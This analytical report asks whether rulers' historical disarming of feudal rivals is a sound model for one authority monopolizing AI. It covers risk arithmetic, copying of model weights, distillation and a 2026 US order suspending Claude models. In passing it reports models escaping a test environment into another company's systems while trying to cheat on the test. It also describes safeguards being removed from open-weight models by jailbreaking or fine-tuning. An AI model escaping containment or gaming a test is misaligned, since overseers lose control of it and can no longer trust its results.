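# Where disarming territorial rivals fails as a model for monopolizing AI

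## How rulers disarmed their rivals, and why this is proposed as a model for AI

In medieval Europe, a king was one armed lord among many. Dukes, bishops and towns had their own soldiers and walls, and used them against one another and sometimes against the king. Over several centuries, the stronger rulers disarmed these rivals, and the territories they pacified became modern states, in which only the government may keep an army. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now treat this history as a precedent. They argue that if AI becomes as dangerous as an army, no government can leave it in private hands, and a single authority will have to take control of it. Their argument rests on what this report calls the "disarmament model", the claim that some authority can and should monopolize AI the way rulers monopolized armed force, by taking it from rivals.

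### From many armed lords to one

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he described a modern state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within ..." He chose force rather than aims as the defining feature because political associations have at some time taken on nearly every task. In earlier times, all sorts of groups, beginning with the clan, used force as a matter of course. By "legitimate" Weber meant only that people consider the force rightful. People outside the state may also use force, but only as far as the state permits. A licensed guard who wrestles a thief to the ground, for example, is using a right that the state grants and could withdraw.

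Weber also described how rulers reached this position. Under feudalism a vassal, who held his land from an overlord and owed him service in return, ran the district at his own expense. He and his sub-vassals brought their own equipment and provisions to war. The overlord's hold on them rested on little more than personal loyalty and the fact that their title to the land came from him. A ruler who armed and fed his troops from his own armories and granaries was much more secure. In Weber's account, the modern state begins when a prince sets out to expropriate everyone who possesses the means of war, administration and finance "in their own right". He thought this process completely paralleled the rise of the capitalist enterprise, which separated independent producers from their tools. The prince took mostly physical things, and by the end of the process no official personally owned the money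 he paid out or the weapons he commanded.

In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), the German sociologist Norbert Elias proposed what he called the monopoly mechanism to explain how one prince comes to dominate the others. Linklater and Mennell (2010), in *Norbert Elias, The Civilizing Process*, follow his account from about the eleventh century, in the lands that the Frankish empire had once governed. A number of lords of roughly equal strength compete for territory. Even a lord with little ambition wants the adjoining land, if only to keep it from a neighbor who would otherwise soon be twice his size. The winners go on to compete with other winners, and the losers come to depend on those who beat them. In the sociologist Frank Elwell's summary, *Norbert Elias*, the struggle continues until a single victor has replaced free competition with a monopoly and allocates all the opportunities himself.

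For centuries, though, conquered territories kept breaking up, and the contest started over. A king whose wealth consisted of land had to reward his followers with land, which gave them both an income and a base from which they or their heirs could defy the crown. Elias thought that money ended this cycle. A ruler who could tax a trading economy paid his officials and soldiers in fees and salaries, which they could not turn into rival principalities. Hired infantry, later with firearms, freed him from dependence on mounted nobles. He used armed force to secure taxes and spent the taxes on more armed force, so the two monopolies grew together. Elias drew on reports by Venetian ambassadors to France, who found it remarkable that the French government first worked out its expenses and then levied the money to meet them. By then nobody inside the realm could build fortifications or use weapons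 without the ruler's consent.

Elias wrote that the mechanism, once set in motion, proceeds "like clockwork", and the historian Geoffrey Barraclough, in a 1982 review, accused him of a mechanical view of history. Linklater and Mennell think this is a misreading. They compare the mechanism to a clockwork toy, which runs straight across the carpet unless it hits something. Germany, for example, stayed fragmented much longer than France or England. Elias described a tendency that depended on certain conditions, above all taxes paid in money. Anyone who applies the theory to another age has to check whether those conditions hold there.

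The *Edict of 1626 ordering the demolition of the feudal castles in France*, published by the Hanover Historical Texts Project, shows what disarmament meant in practice. In it, King Louis XIII ordered the destruction of all strongholds in the interior of the kingdom, both castles and fortified towns, including their ancient walls where necessary. He argued that useless garrisons cost money and that the strongholds sheltered people who disturbed the provinces "on the least provocation". He added that assemblies of the estates, which represented the orders of society, had repeatedly asked for the demolitions. He spared fortresses on the frontier and in important passes because he still had to defend against foreign rulers. A castle is a nearly ideal target for such an order because everyone in the district knows where it is, laborers can pull it down, and its owner cannot build another in secret.

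In Elias's account, rulers who had defeated their rivals needed many tax collectors, judges and officers to run a large monopoly, and the more they needed, the more they became "dependent on their dependents". What had been one family's property gradually came under the control of wider groups. Linklater and Mennell cite the historian Pieter Spierenburg's observation that even the French revolutionaries did not challenge the monopoly of force and taxation itself, but wanted a share in owning it. Elwell stresses that Elias expected any monopoly with an elaborate division of labor to end up spreading its benefits more evenly, with reversals along the way. On this view, subjects can come to live with, and even govern, a monopoly that began in conquest.

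### Why armed equals might want a single authority

Elias explained how one ruler prevailed, but he did not argue that people should welcome it. Writers still turn to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes for that argument, which he made in *Leviathan* (1651), just after the English Civil War.

Hobbes began with the claim that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. So nobody is strong enough to be safe, and everyone has about the same hope of getting what he wants. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Even someone who only wants to go on farming a good field must expect others to arrive together and drive him off it, and may attack first for safety. Hobbes called this motive "diffidence", meaning distrust, and counted it among the causes of quarrel along with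 competition and glory. He concluded that people live in a condition of war as long as they have no common power that keeps them all in awe.

Hobbes thought that each person should be willing to give up his natural right to everything if the others do so too. But anyone who disarms first while the others hold back exposes himself to attack, and a promise to follow means little if no one can punish those who break it. Hobbes therefore concluded that all must give their power and strength to one man or one assembly, the Leviathan of the title, whose threat of punishment makes it safe for everyone else to keep their word.

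The disarmament model combines Hobbes's reasoning with the kings' method of defeating their rivals. Hobbes's sovereign, at least in this version, gains power through a covenant among his future subjects, whereas Elias's victor defeats his competitors one by one. Hobbes also offered his remedy to people within one commonwealth and left sovereigns themselves with no power above them.

### What there is to take in the case of AI

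A lord's power depended on a few physical objects, and the equivalents for AI are less obvious. Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until they yield useful output. The weights are stored as ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files and suitable machines can run the model. The other main ingredient is compute, a term for both the chips and data centers that train and run models and the amount of calculation they perform. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes vastly more compute than answering a single question.

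Developers also differ in what they release. The owner of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send requests and receive answers, but they never get a copy of the model, and the owner can cut off their access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download, change and run them. Many people, including the writers below, loosely call this "open source". A government that wanted to take AI away from somebody might therefore target the weights, the chips, a company and its staff, or the users' access.

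### Who draws the comparison

The comparison became widely known in early March 2026 through a dispute between the United States government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Relations broke down over limits that Anthropic set on military use.

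Ben Thompson gave the barest form of the argument in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in Stratechery, his newsletter on technology and business. Amodei had said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson proposed to take the comparison literally. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the American military, he argued, the government would have every incentive to destroy that company. To the extent that AI reaches the level of nuclear weapons, he continued, Anthropic is building a base of power that might rival the armed forces, and the United States cannot tolerate an "independent power structure" that seeks independence from its control. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves the use of its models to Congress and the President, or the government destroys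 the company or removes Amodei. Thompson also agreed with the democratic argument that elected officials, not company executives, should decide how the military acts, but his own argument does not depend on it.

That last point helps explain why people read the article so differently, since an argument based on who holds armed force can support a dictatorship as well as an elected government. The blogger John Gruber (2026) read the article as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel, whom he quotes, called it "a full-throated case for fascism".

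About a week after the break, Noah Smith, an economics blogger, sided with Thompson and made the argument in Weber's terms. A nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force, he argued in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, because a government that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or keep anyone safe. American law therefore restricts weapons according to their power. A citizen may own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. The owner of one nuclear bomb could not defeat the American military, but he could destroy any city he chose and nobody could stop him. Many people in the industry expect frontier AI to be at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so a company that insists on keeping full control of it is, in effect, asking to be allowed nuclear weapons. Smith extended the argument to superintelligence,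 meaning AI far beyond human ability. If such a system remained obedient to its makers, the head of the company would be emperor of the Earth, or one of a handful of warlords whom no government could resist. In his view, AI companies can try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and there is "no third option".

Smith also worried about the general public. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, might soon enable one angry teenager to do damage that once required a trained group, for example with an engineered virus. Anyone can use such agents, and the main barrier to misuse is the safeguards that the companies build in, which they admit can fail. He granted that society lets people drive cars, which also kill, because the economy would suffer badly without them, and that agents promise similar gains. Still, this problem is much wider than the ambitions of a few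 chief executives, because a state could subdue every AI company on its soil and still face attacks by individuals using agents.

Neither man claimed that AI had already reached the point where their argument fully applied. Thompson said current models obviously do not rival the American military, and Smith wrote about what governments will do once frontier AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Nor did they defend the government's behavior. Smith disliked the Defense Secretary's style and complained of the administration's "lawlessness". He quoted at length from the writer Dean Ball, who thought the rational response was to cancel the contract and regarded the threat to ruin the company as an attack on private property. Smith did not dispute that the government had gone outside the usual norms, but he thought that a question of ultimate power overrides them. He did not discuss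 how a government would carry out the seizure.

Thompson did not want a monopoly of AI. In the same Stratechery article, he wrote that if only closed systems existed, their owners would hold unimaginable power. He argued that the incentives to build competing models are too strong for a few responsible stewards to keep AI to themselves, and that open source is safer because the best defense against AI in a world full of it will be more AI. He demanded that companies be subordinate to the state, which is much less than the disarmament model requires, although readers could easily take his comparison with nuclear weapons to imply the rest.

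Samuel Hammond had started from Hobbes more than two years earlier, in a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *AI and Leviathan* (2023) opens by imagining that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People might change their customs and stop minding, adapt with lead underwear and thicker walls, or ban the glasses and set up an authority with the power to inspect everybody's spectacles and punish offenders. A general understanding not to wear the glasses would not last, because each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do, even if everyone would prefer a world without them. Hammond considers AI barely different from the glasses, because it already extracts hidden information from ordinary signals. He expects dangerous misuse to be rare, but rare dangers can lead to rules for everyone, and he cites the changes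 at airports after the attacks of September 2001.

In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond restated Hobbes in the language of economics. He argued that the case for a Leviathan rests on a negative externality, a harm that one person's actions impose on others. The more a technology enables individuals to do, the more often they get in one another's way, and great harm of this kind tends to come with either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. He applied this argument to the rise of the nation-state. Around the time printing spread, Europe's scattered kingdoms and principalities consolidated, built armies and professional tax services, and forced their neighbors to do the same. Individual rights and the rule of law developed later, inside the strong states that resulted. He predicted that governments that come to see AI as a threat to their sovereignty will "be tempted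 to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion".

Hammond meant this as a forecast and a warning. He hoped to avoid both the collapse of the state and an AI Leviathan, by which he meant a worldwide order kept by surveillance. He wanted governments to adopt AI themselves and change along with society, and was not arguing for a pause in AI development. He hoped that defensive uses of AI would make adaptation easier than prohibition. He was torn on open source, which checks monopoly by the state or a few giant firms but could hasten the Leviathan its champions fear if dangerous abilities spread faster than the defenses against them. He also doubted that liberal governments would have the strength for a clampdown, since AI was spreading much faster in the private sector. The default future in his third Foundation for American Innovation essay is a kind of feudalism, in which slow governments lose their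 functions, including security, to private cities and companies. He deferred his preferred alternative, a "constrained AI Leviathan", to a fourth part.

### The disarmament model in six premises

So the full comparison belongs to none of these writers. Thompson and Smith insist that a state must be supreme over anyone who holds a weapon of such power, and Hammond explains why a frightened society might accept an authority that takes it away. To get from there to a monopoly of AI on the pattern of the early modern kings, one has to assume that AI resembles the arms and castles of a feudal lord in several particular ways, and that whoever takes it will be placed as the kings were. Written out, the assumptions are these:

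1. Being strongest is enough. A king did not have to collect every sword in the country. He had to be able to defeat any lord or league of lords, and could then let people keep what he chose to allow. A government would be secure in the same way once its own AI outmatched everyone else's.

2. Taking the thing from a rival leaves the rival without it. When the king's men had razed a castle, its lord had no castle. Seizing a model would have to deprive its former holder just as completely.

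3. What rivals need is bulky and can be found. Walls, cannon and garrisons are hard to hide from a royal official with a horse. In AI the nearest equivalents are data centers and the chips inside them.

4. Disarmed rivals stay disarmed. A new fortress meant years of building in plain view, and the ruler could stop the work at any stage. A developer who had lost a model would have to find it about as hard to produce another of equal ability.

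5. Someone can subdue all rivals at a bearable cost. Elias's victor managed it one neighbor at a time, with soldiers whom he paid out of a growing tax revenue. For AI there would have to be an authority that can reach every holder who matters, wherever that holder is.

6. The monopolist still depends on many people, who restrain it. Kings could not rule without an administrative staff, the soldiers and officials who carried out their orders, and this need gave other people a hold over them. The first five premises concern whether anyone could establish a monopoly of AI. This one concerns whether it would be safe to live under.

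## What a monopoly of AI would have to exclude

Premise 1 of the disarmament model is that being strongest is enough, so a government with the best AI could let others keep theirs. Whether the government would then be safe depends on what a monopoly has to exclude, and "monopoly" has three senses.

### Three senses of monopoly

A ruler has an exclusive right to something if only he may authorize its use, whoever holds it. He has preponderance if others also hold it but he can defeat any one of them. He has exclusive possession if nobody else holds it.

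Weber's monopoly of legitimate force is an exclusive right to decide who may use force. Hunters and licensed guards can own guns, but the state claims that they may fire them only on its terms. That claim would mean little if gun owners could defeat the army, so the state also needs a preponderance of force. Its advantage is usually so large that it can tolerate millions of privately owned rifles. Weber's definition does not require exclusive possession, and few governments have sought it for weapons in general.

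States try to control who possesses a few weapons, such as the nuclear bomb. As Smith pointed out in Noahpinion, the owner of a nuclear bomb could destroy a city without being able to defeat the army. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes treaties that deny states the underlying technology, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from bans on a finished weapon, caps on numbers and rules about use. Non-proliferation treaties restrict who possesses something, while rules about use come closer to an exclusive right.

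### When strength does not protect

Having far greater power than his rivals protects a ruler because they have little reason to start a fight they cannot win, and because they expect to be punished if they attack. This deterred feudal lords fairly well, since they wanted to keep their lands and their lives, but it does not deter a person who can do enormous damage before anyone stops him and does not care what happens afterward.

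Whether a weak attacker can do such damage depends on the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and of defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, proposed a way to measure it. Let D be what the defender spends, and let A be the least an attacker must spend to expect some chosen degree of success against that defense. The ratio is then

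R = D / A

and a larger R means an easier attack. If a country spends $1 million on its border and an invader needs $3 million to break through, R is one third. A technology is offense-dominant when attack is much cheaper than defense, so that R is far above 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that R is 100,000. A government that spends $10 billion on defense is then open to anyone with $100,000, and it does not help that its army could crush him the next morning. An offense-dominant weapon makes a subject and his government equals in Hobbes's sense, since the weaker can kill the stronger.

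Garfinkel and Dafoe define the offense-defense balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents, so a single verdict on AI as a whole would mean little. The essay *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* goes further and denies that technologies have any fixed balance. It argues that strategy and politics mostly determine how a weapon affects peace, though AI and especially biotechnology are partial exceptions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases its claim that AI is "often offense dominant" on two areas, biology and critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

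### How the danger grows with the number of holders

If one small holder can cause a catastrophe, the number of holders matters a great deal. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but he argued that for almost any terrible act, some small fraction of people would commit it, out of hatred, for extortion, in a delusion or just to see what happens. He called those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and if enough people have the means, some of them will belong to this group.

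The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that any one holder causes a disaster in a given year, and N the number of holders. Each holder gets through the year without a disaster with probability 1−p. If the holders are independent of one another, all of them do so with probability (1−p)^N, and the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1−p)^N

If p is 0.1%, a number chosen only for the example, ten holders give a chance of about 1% a year, and 1,000 holders give about 63%. Ten is a realistic figure for the makers of frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, put their number in the United States at five to ten firms. The number of people who can use a model of a given ability can be much larger, especially once someone publishes the weights.

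In the formula, risk grows with the number of years as well as the number of holders, so ten holders over a decade run the same risk as 100 holders in one year, about 9.5%. Even a sole monopolist carries a 0.1% risk each year. Going from ten holders to one lowers the annual risk by less than one percentage point, and someone who fears what a single master of AI might do could reasonably prefer ten. The calculation is a much better argument against thousands of holders than against ten.

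The assumption that holders fail independently is a strong one. If all 1,000 relied on the same safeguard, and it failed completely in one year out of a thousand, the yearly chance of any disaster would drop from 63% to 0.1%, but a thousand disasters could happen at once when it failed. Holders also differ in how careful they are. With ten careful laboratories and one reckless one, most of the danger comes from the reckless one, which a government that licenses holders would try to keep out. Imitation would not change the chance of a first disaster, but it would make further ones more likely. Bostrom expected that after one such attack the idea would be familiar everywhere.

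A government can also try to lower p. Leaving accidents aside, p is the chance that a holder attempts something terrible multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Defense lowers the chance of success. To keep the yearly risk at about 1% while the number of holders grows from ten to 1,000, defenders would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts that used to succeed. Much of the disagreement about premise 1 is over whether they could do that.

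### Rifles, bombs, pathogens and models

With millions of rifles in private hands, somebody will almost certainly commit murder with one this year. States can tolerate this, and need only a preponderance of force, because each crime is small relative to the state and the police can usually arrest the killer before he does much more harm.

Disarming territorial rivals does not protect against nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War American program to intercept incoming missiles, which never produced a reliable defense. Nuclear powers survive one another through deterrence, which works better because they are few and mostly want to live. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons in 2019, and no other group is believed ever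 to have had one. He did not find it alarming for a handful of actors to have the means if only one in a million would use them. He worried more about circumstances in which an ordinary leader would see an advantage in striking first.

Pathogens are worse, as Bostrom's comparison shows. If five semi-skilled people could build one crude nuclear device in a year, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, with the same effort, make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he thought civilization would probably fall within a few years, since only one team has to succeed. An army is no use against a virus that is already spreading, and the virus keeps copying itself while researchers develop a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that suggests offense currently has the advantage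 in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. A government would need to be the only holder of such a weapon, or to keep the number of holders very small and watch them closely.

A capable general model can be harmless in one task and as dangerous as a weapons laboratory in another. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, points out that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old and crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance. So there is no obvious line between models that a government can tolerate and models that it cannot, and the line would depend on the worst thing a determined user could do with a given model. The owner of a hosted model can refuse dangerous requests, so its users have the dangerous ability only if they get around the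 refusals, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all of its abilities.

### Guarding the laboratories instead

A more basic objection in the same commentary is that AI is "not a weapon at all" but a general-purpose technology. On this view, AI is only one of several things that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Another is having more people with doctorates in physics, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

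A state could leave AI models alone and guard the things they need in order to do harm. A model cannot infect anyone unless somebody cultures a virus in a laboratory, with equipment and materials bought from suppliers. A chief executive with a brilliant model but no soldiers cannot hold a city, and the police can cut the power to his data center. Bostrom suggested measures of this kind for biology, including background checks on laboratory staff and limits on who may own a machine that makes DNA. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order for everyone else.

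The usual reply is that general ability includes the ability to obtain things. In Smith's scenario in Noahpinion, the angry teenager has no laboratory, so he tells his AI agent to find one that will make the virus and mail him a sample. The example is invented, and a laboratory that checked its orders properly would stop him. But a capable agent can also set up a plausible company, split an order among suppliers or look for a laboratory that does not check, so whoever guards the inputs has to leave no gaps anywhere.

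Some harm requires no laboratory, because the machines an attacker would target are already connected to the internet. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an attacker who makes digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Nobody is known to have done this with AI, but a smaller attack in 2026 did widespread, though far from catastrophic, harm and showed how little one operator now needs. *Agents Gone Wild*, a report by the security company GreyNoise, says that a probably Russian-speaking attacker used AI on August 31 to write and test attacks on PaperCut, a program for managing printers. He practiced on his own laboratory network, then broke into 440 systems in 48 countries, including those of 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The victims were 395 organizations (Markovic 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut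 flaws to breach 395 organizations*). *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z (Ezra and Zhang 2026), reports that half of them were schools and that the attacker used a cheap open-weight model.

The objection holds when a weapon depends on something scarce, as the atomic bomb depends on plutonium. It is weaker for pathogens and weakest for attacks on software. When the ingredients are ordinary, guarding them can be more oppressive than guarding the model. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, the authorities confiscate window glass and raid homes.

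### Whether the leader's advantage is enough

Premise 1 has a better defense than the claim that AI is harmless. A government with the best AI, or with the best AI companies on its side, could use it to protect everyone else. It could find software flaws before attackers do, screen DNA orders and speed up the search for vaccines. Weaker models held by others might then matter as little as rifles do. Thompson meant something similar when he called more AI the best defense against AI, though he wanted many defenders and no single leader.

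Garfinkel and Dafoe give a theoretical reason to take this seriously. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, when both sides invest more, the extra investment first favors the attacker and later the defender. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the enemy can walk around it. While defenses are thin, more resources help an attacker find such gaps, but a defender who keeps building eventually closes them. As an article in War on the Rocks explains the idea, a defender of software would eventually find every flaw. This assumes that programmers don't add flaws as fast as defenders remove them. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the pattern might also hold for defense against drone swarms but probably not for missile defense.

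The best evidence that a leader's advantage can work comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its public rivals at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not make it generally available. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) compared the large American firms named as members of the program with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already using at the time of disclosure, which suggests that defenders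 had begun to find flaws before attackers did.

The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. Their share fell only because the total number of disclosed flaws rose, so the study provides no evidence that the firms suffered fewer attacks. Mosk also could not observe whether customers installed the repairs. The PaperCut attacker relied on customers who had not. According to Ezra and Zhang, the two flaws he used had been public for four days. Defenders elsewhere had much better models than his, but this did not protect the schools. Repairs to power grids and water systems can be delayed for years, because operators cannot interrupt the service or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

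An advantage of this kind also has to last. RUSI, a British defense think tank, noted that OpenAI had already introduced a cyber model and that a Chinese security company had reported progress on another system, and it expected the ability to spread. It argued that if both sides can find the same flaws, the contest moves to tasks AI does less well, such as recruiting an insider. A leader also has more to defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that cheap cyberattacks may let a small country threaten the many digital targets of an advanced one. In December 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for all organizations.

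For software, better evidence could settle much of this. It would need to show whether the number of successful attacks falls once attackers and defenders have equally good models, how quickly repairs reach the machines that need them, and how much damage someone with a year-old model can do to a well-defended target. The historical record of deaths in war is a poor substitute because, as *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out, it does not measure the balance between offense and defense, though some people cite it as a sign that the balance hardly ever changes.

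In biology, the questions would be how often suppliers catch a disguised order and whether a vaccine can reach people before an engineered virus does. Researchers can test the suppliers with harmless fake orders, but they cannot release a virus to test the vaccine's speed. A government can let others keep models that break into printers, watch what happens, and tighten the rules if it has guessed wrong. With a model that could help a small group cause a pandemic, the first clear evidence of a wrong guess might be the pandemic itself. A government that took this possibility seriously would have to keep others from getting that ability before it knew whether its defenses would hold, and preponderance does not help it do that.

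## Copies that remain after a model is seized

A government that does not trust its defenses has to take the dangerous ability away from the people who already have it. Premise 2 of the disarmament model is that seizing something from a rival leaves the rival without it. This is plainly true of a castle, so the rulers Elias describes never had to worry about it. It is usually false of a computer file, because the rival may still have a copy. Even so, a government can shut down some models as completely as a king could destroy a fortress.

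### Why a file is harder to take than a cannon

Economists call a good "rival" when one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else, and "non-rival" when any number of people can use it at once. A cannon is rival, so when the king's men seized one from a lord, the king gained a cannon and the lord lost one. Model weights are non-rival, like a recipe, which a cook still knows after somebody else learns it. A copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original, and making it takes nothing from the owner. A government that seizes a company's hard drives gains the model, but the company loses it only if those drives held the last copy.

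Copying is quick even for very large models. The size of the file is the number of parameters, another word for the individual weights, multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is a file of one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A byte is eight bits, so a line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds

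or about two hours and 13 minutes. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*. At half a byte each, a common way to shrink a model, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes and need about three hours. If everyone who received the one-terabyte file at once sent it to one new person, the number of copies would double every two and a quarter hours and pass 1,000 within a day.

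A government that deletes 99 of a model's 100 copies has achieved very little if the last holder is willing to share, whereas a king who razed 99 of 100 castles had removed nearly all the danger, because the last lord could not turn his one castle back into 100. Suppose the government finds each copy with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all k copies is then q^k. If q is 99%, that chance is about 90% for 10 copies, 37% for 100, and one in 23,000 for 1,000.

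A government that seizes a model cannot be sure it has every copy, because nobody can prove that they have not kept another. When a ruler demolished a rival's castle, anyone could see the ruins. The government can order a company's executives to delete every copy and prosecute them if one turns up later. They will probably obey, because they have offices, bank accounts and careers to lose. But this control depends on the threat of punishment, which does not work on a stranger abroad who downloaded the file last year. That person does need chips to run the model, and taking someone's chips, like taking their cannon, deprives them of their use.

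### How an ability leaves its owner

The simplest way for copies to remain is for the developer to publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the developer cannot recall them afterward and that users can get past the built-in safeguards. Users can fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further on examples they choose, or jailbreak it, which means wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May 2026 in which safeguards were removed from open-weight models quickly and easily.

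Theft is harder, because an intruder or a dishonest employee has to get the file out of a guarded system. The owner still has the model afterward and may not notice the theft. Defenders of open weights cite this risk. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes a letter that Microsoft organized and 235 companies signed in July 2026, which warned that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." That same month, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Uren recounts that they were trying to cheat on the test, not steal weights, but the incident shows that an AI company's defenses can fail against AI.

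Theft is a particular problem for a government that wants to monopolize AI. If it gathered all the best weights in one place, every foreign intelligence service would want to steal them, and one successful theft would end its exclusive possession. But a thief often has good reason not to share the weights, so a theft may add only one dangerous holder, while publication can add thousands.

Through distillation, a developer can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The developer sends a hosted model a very large number of questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It may then publish the new model. Writing for Anthropic in July 2026, Amodei said that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch. In his view, it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but cannot make them equal or superior.

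People disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Uren quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball, who both doubt that distillation accounts for the model. Ball now works at OpenAI, so he might be expected to blame distillation, since American laboratories are its supposed victims. In their letter, the companies defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked officials not to confuse it with misappropriation.

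A distilled model can learn only from the answers its developer collects. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a set of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of such attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on cyberattacks. If so, the owner of a hosted model can keep a dangerous ability from distillers by blocking public access to answers that demonstrate it. Shutting the model down would prevent anyone from collecting more answers, but the answers already collected are files that their owners can keep using.

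### The order of June 12

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could access two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the directive the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It switched both models off for all customers because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

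The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that hardly any company could release a new model under that standard. On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it ended the order (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

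For those 18 days premise 2 held very well. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to cut off the models, whereas Louis XIII had needed laborers to pull down a castle. Users around the world lost the models because they had no copies, only access to servers that Anthropic controlled. A model hosted on a state's own soil resembles a baron's castle in that officials know who owns it, they can reach the owner, and nobody else has a duplicate.

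The case was unlike a seizure in that Anthropic kept the weights throughout, which is why the models could come back. The government asserted an exclusive right to decide who could use them. If Anthropic had refused, the police could have cut the power to the servers. But such an order works only on copies whose holders obey or whose machines the police can find. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen Mythos 5 in May, the order would not have stopped it from running its copy.

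The government's weak point was its legal authority over access to hosted models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes treating such access as an export as novel. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

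Since then, several members of Congress have proposed a clearer power. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe ones, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November, two Democrats and a Republican in the House published the outline of a third bill, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Even Anthropic, in its protest against the June order, agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

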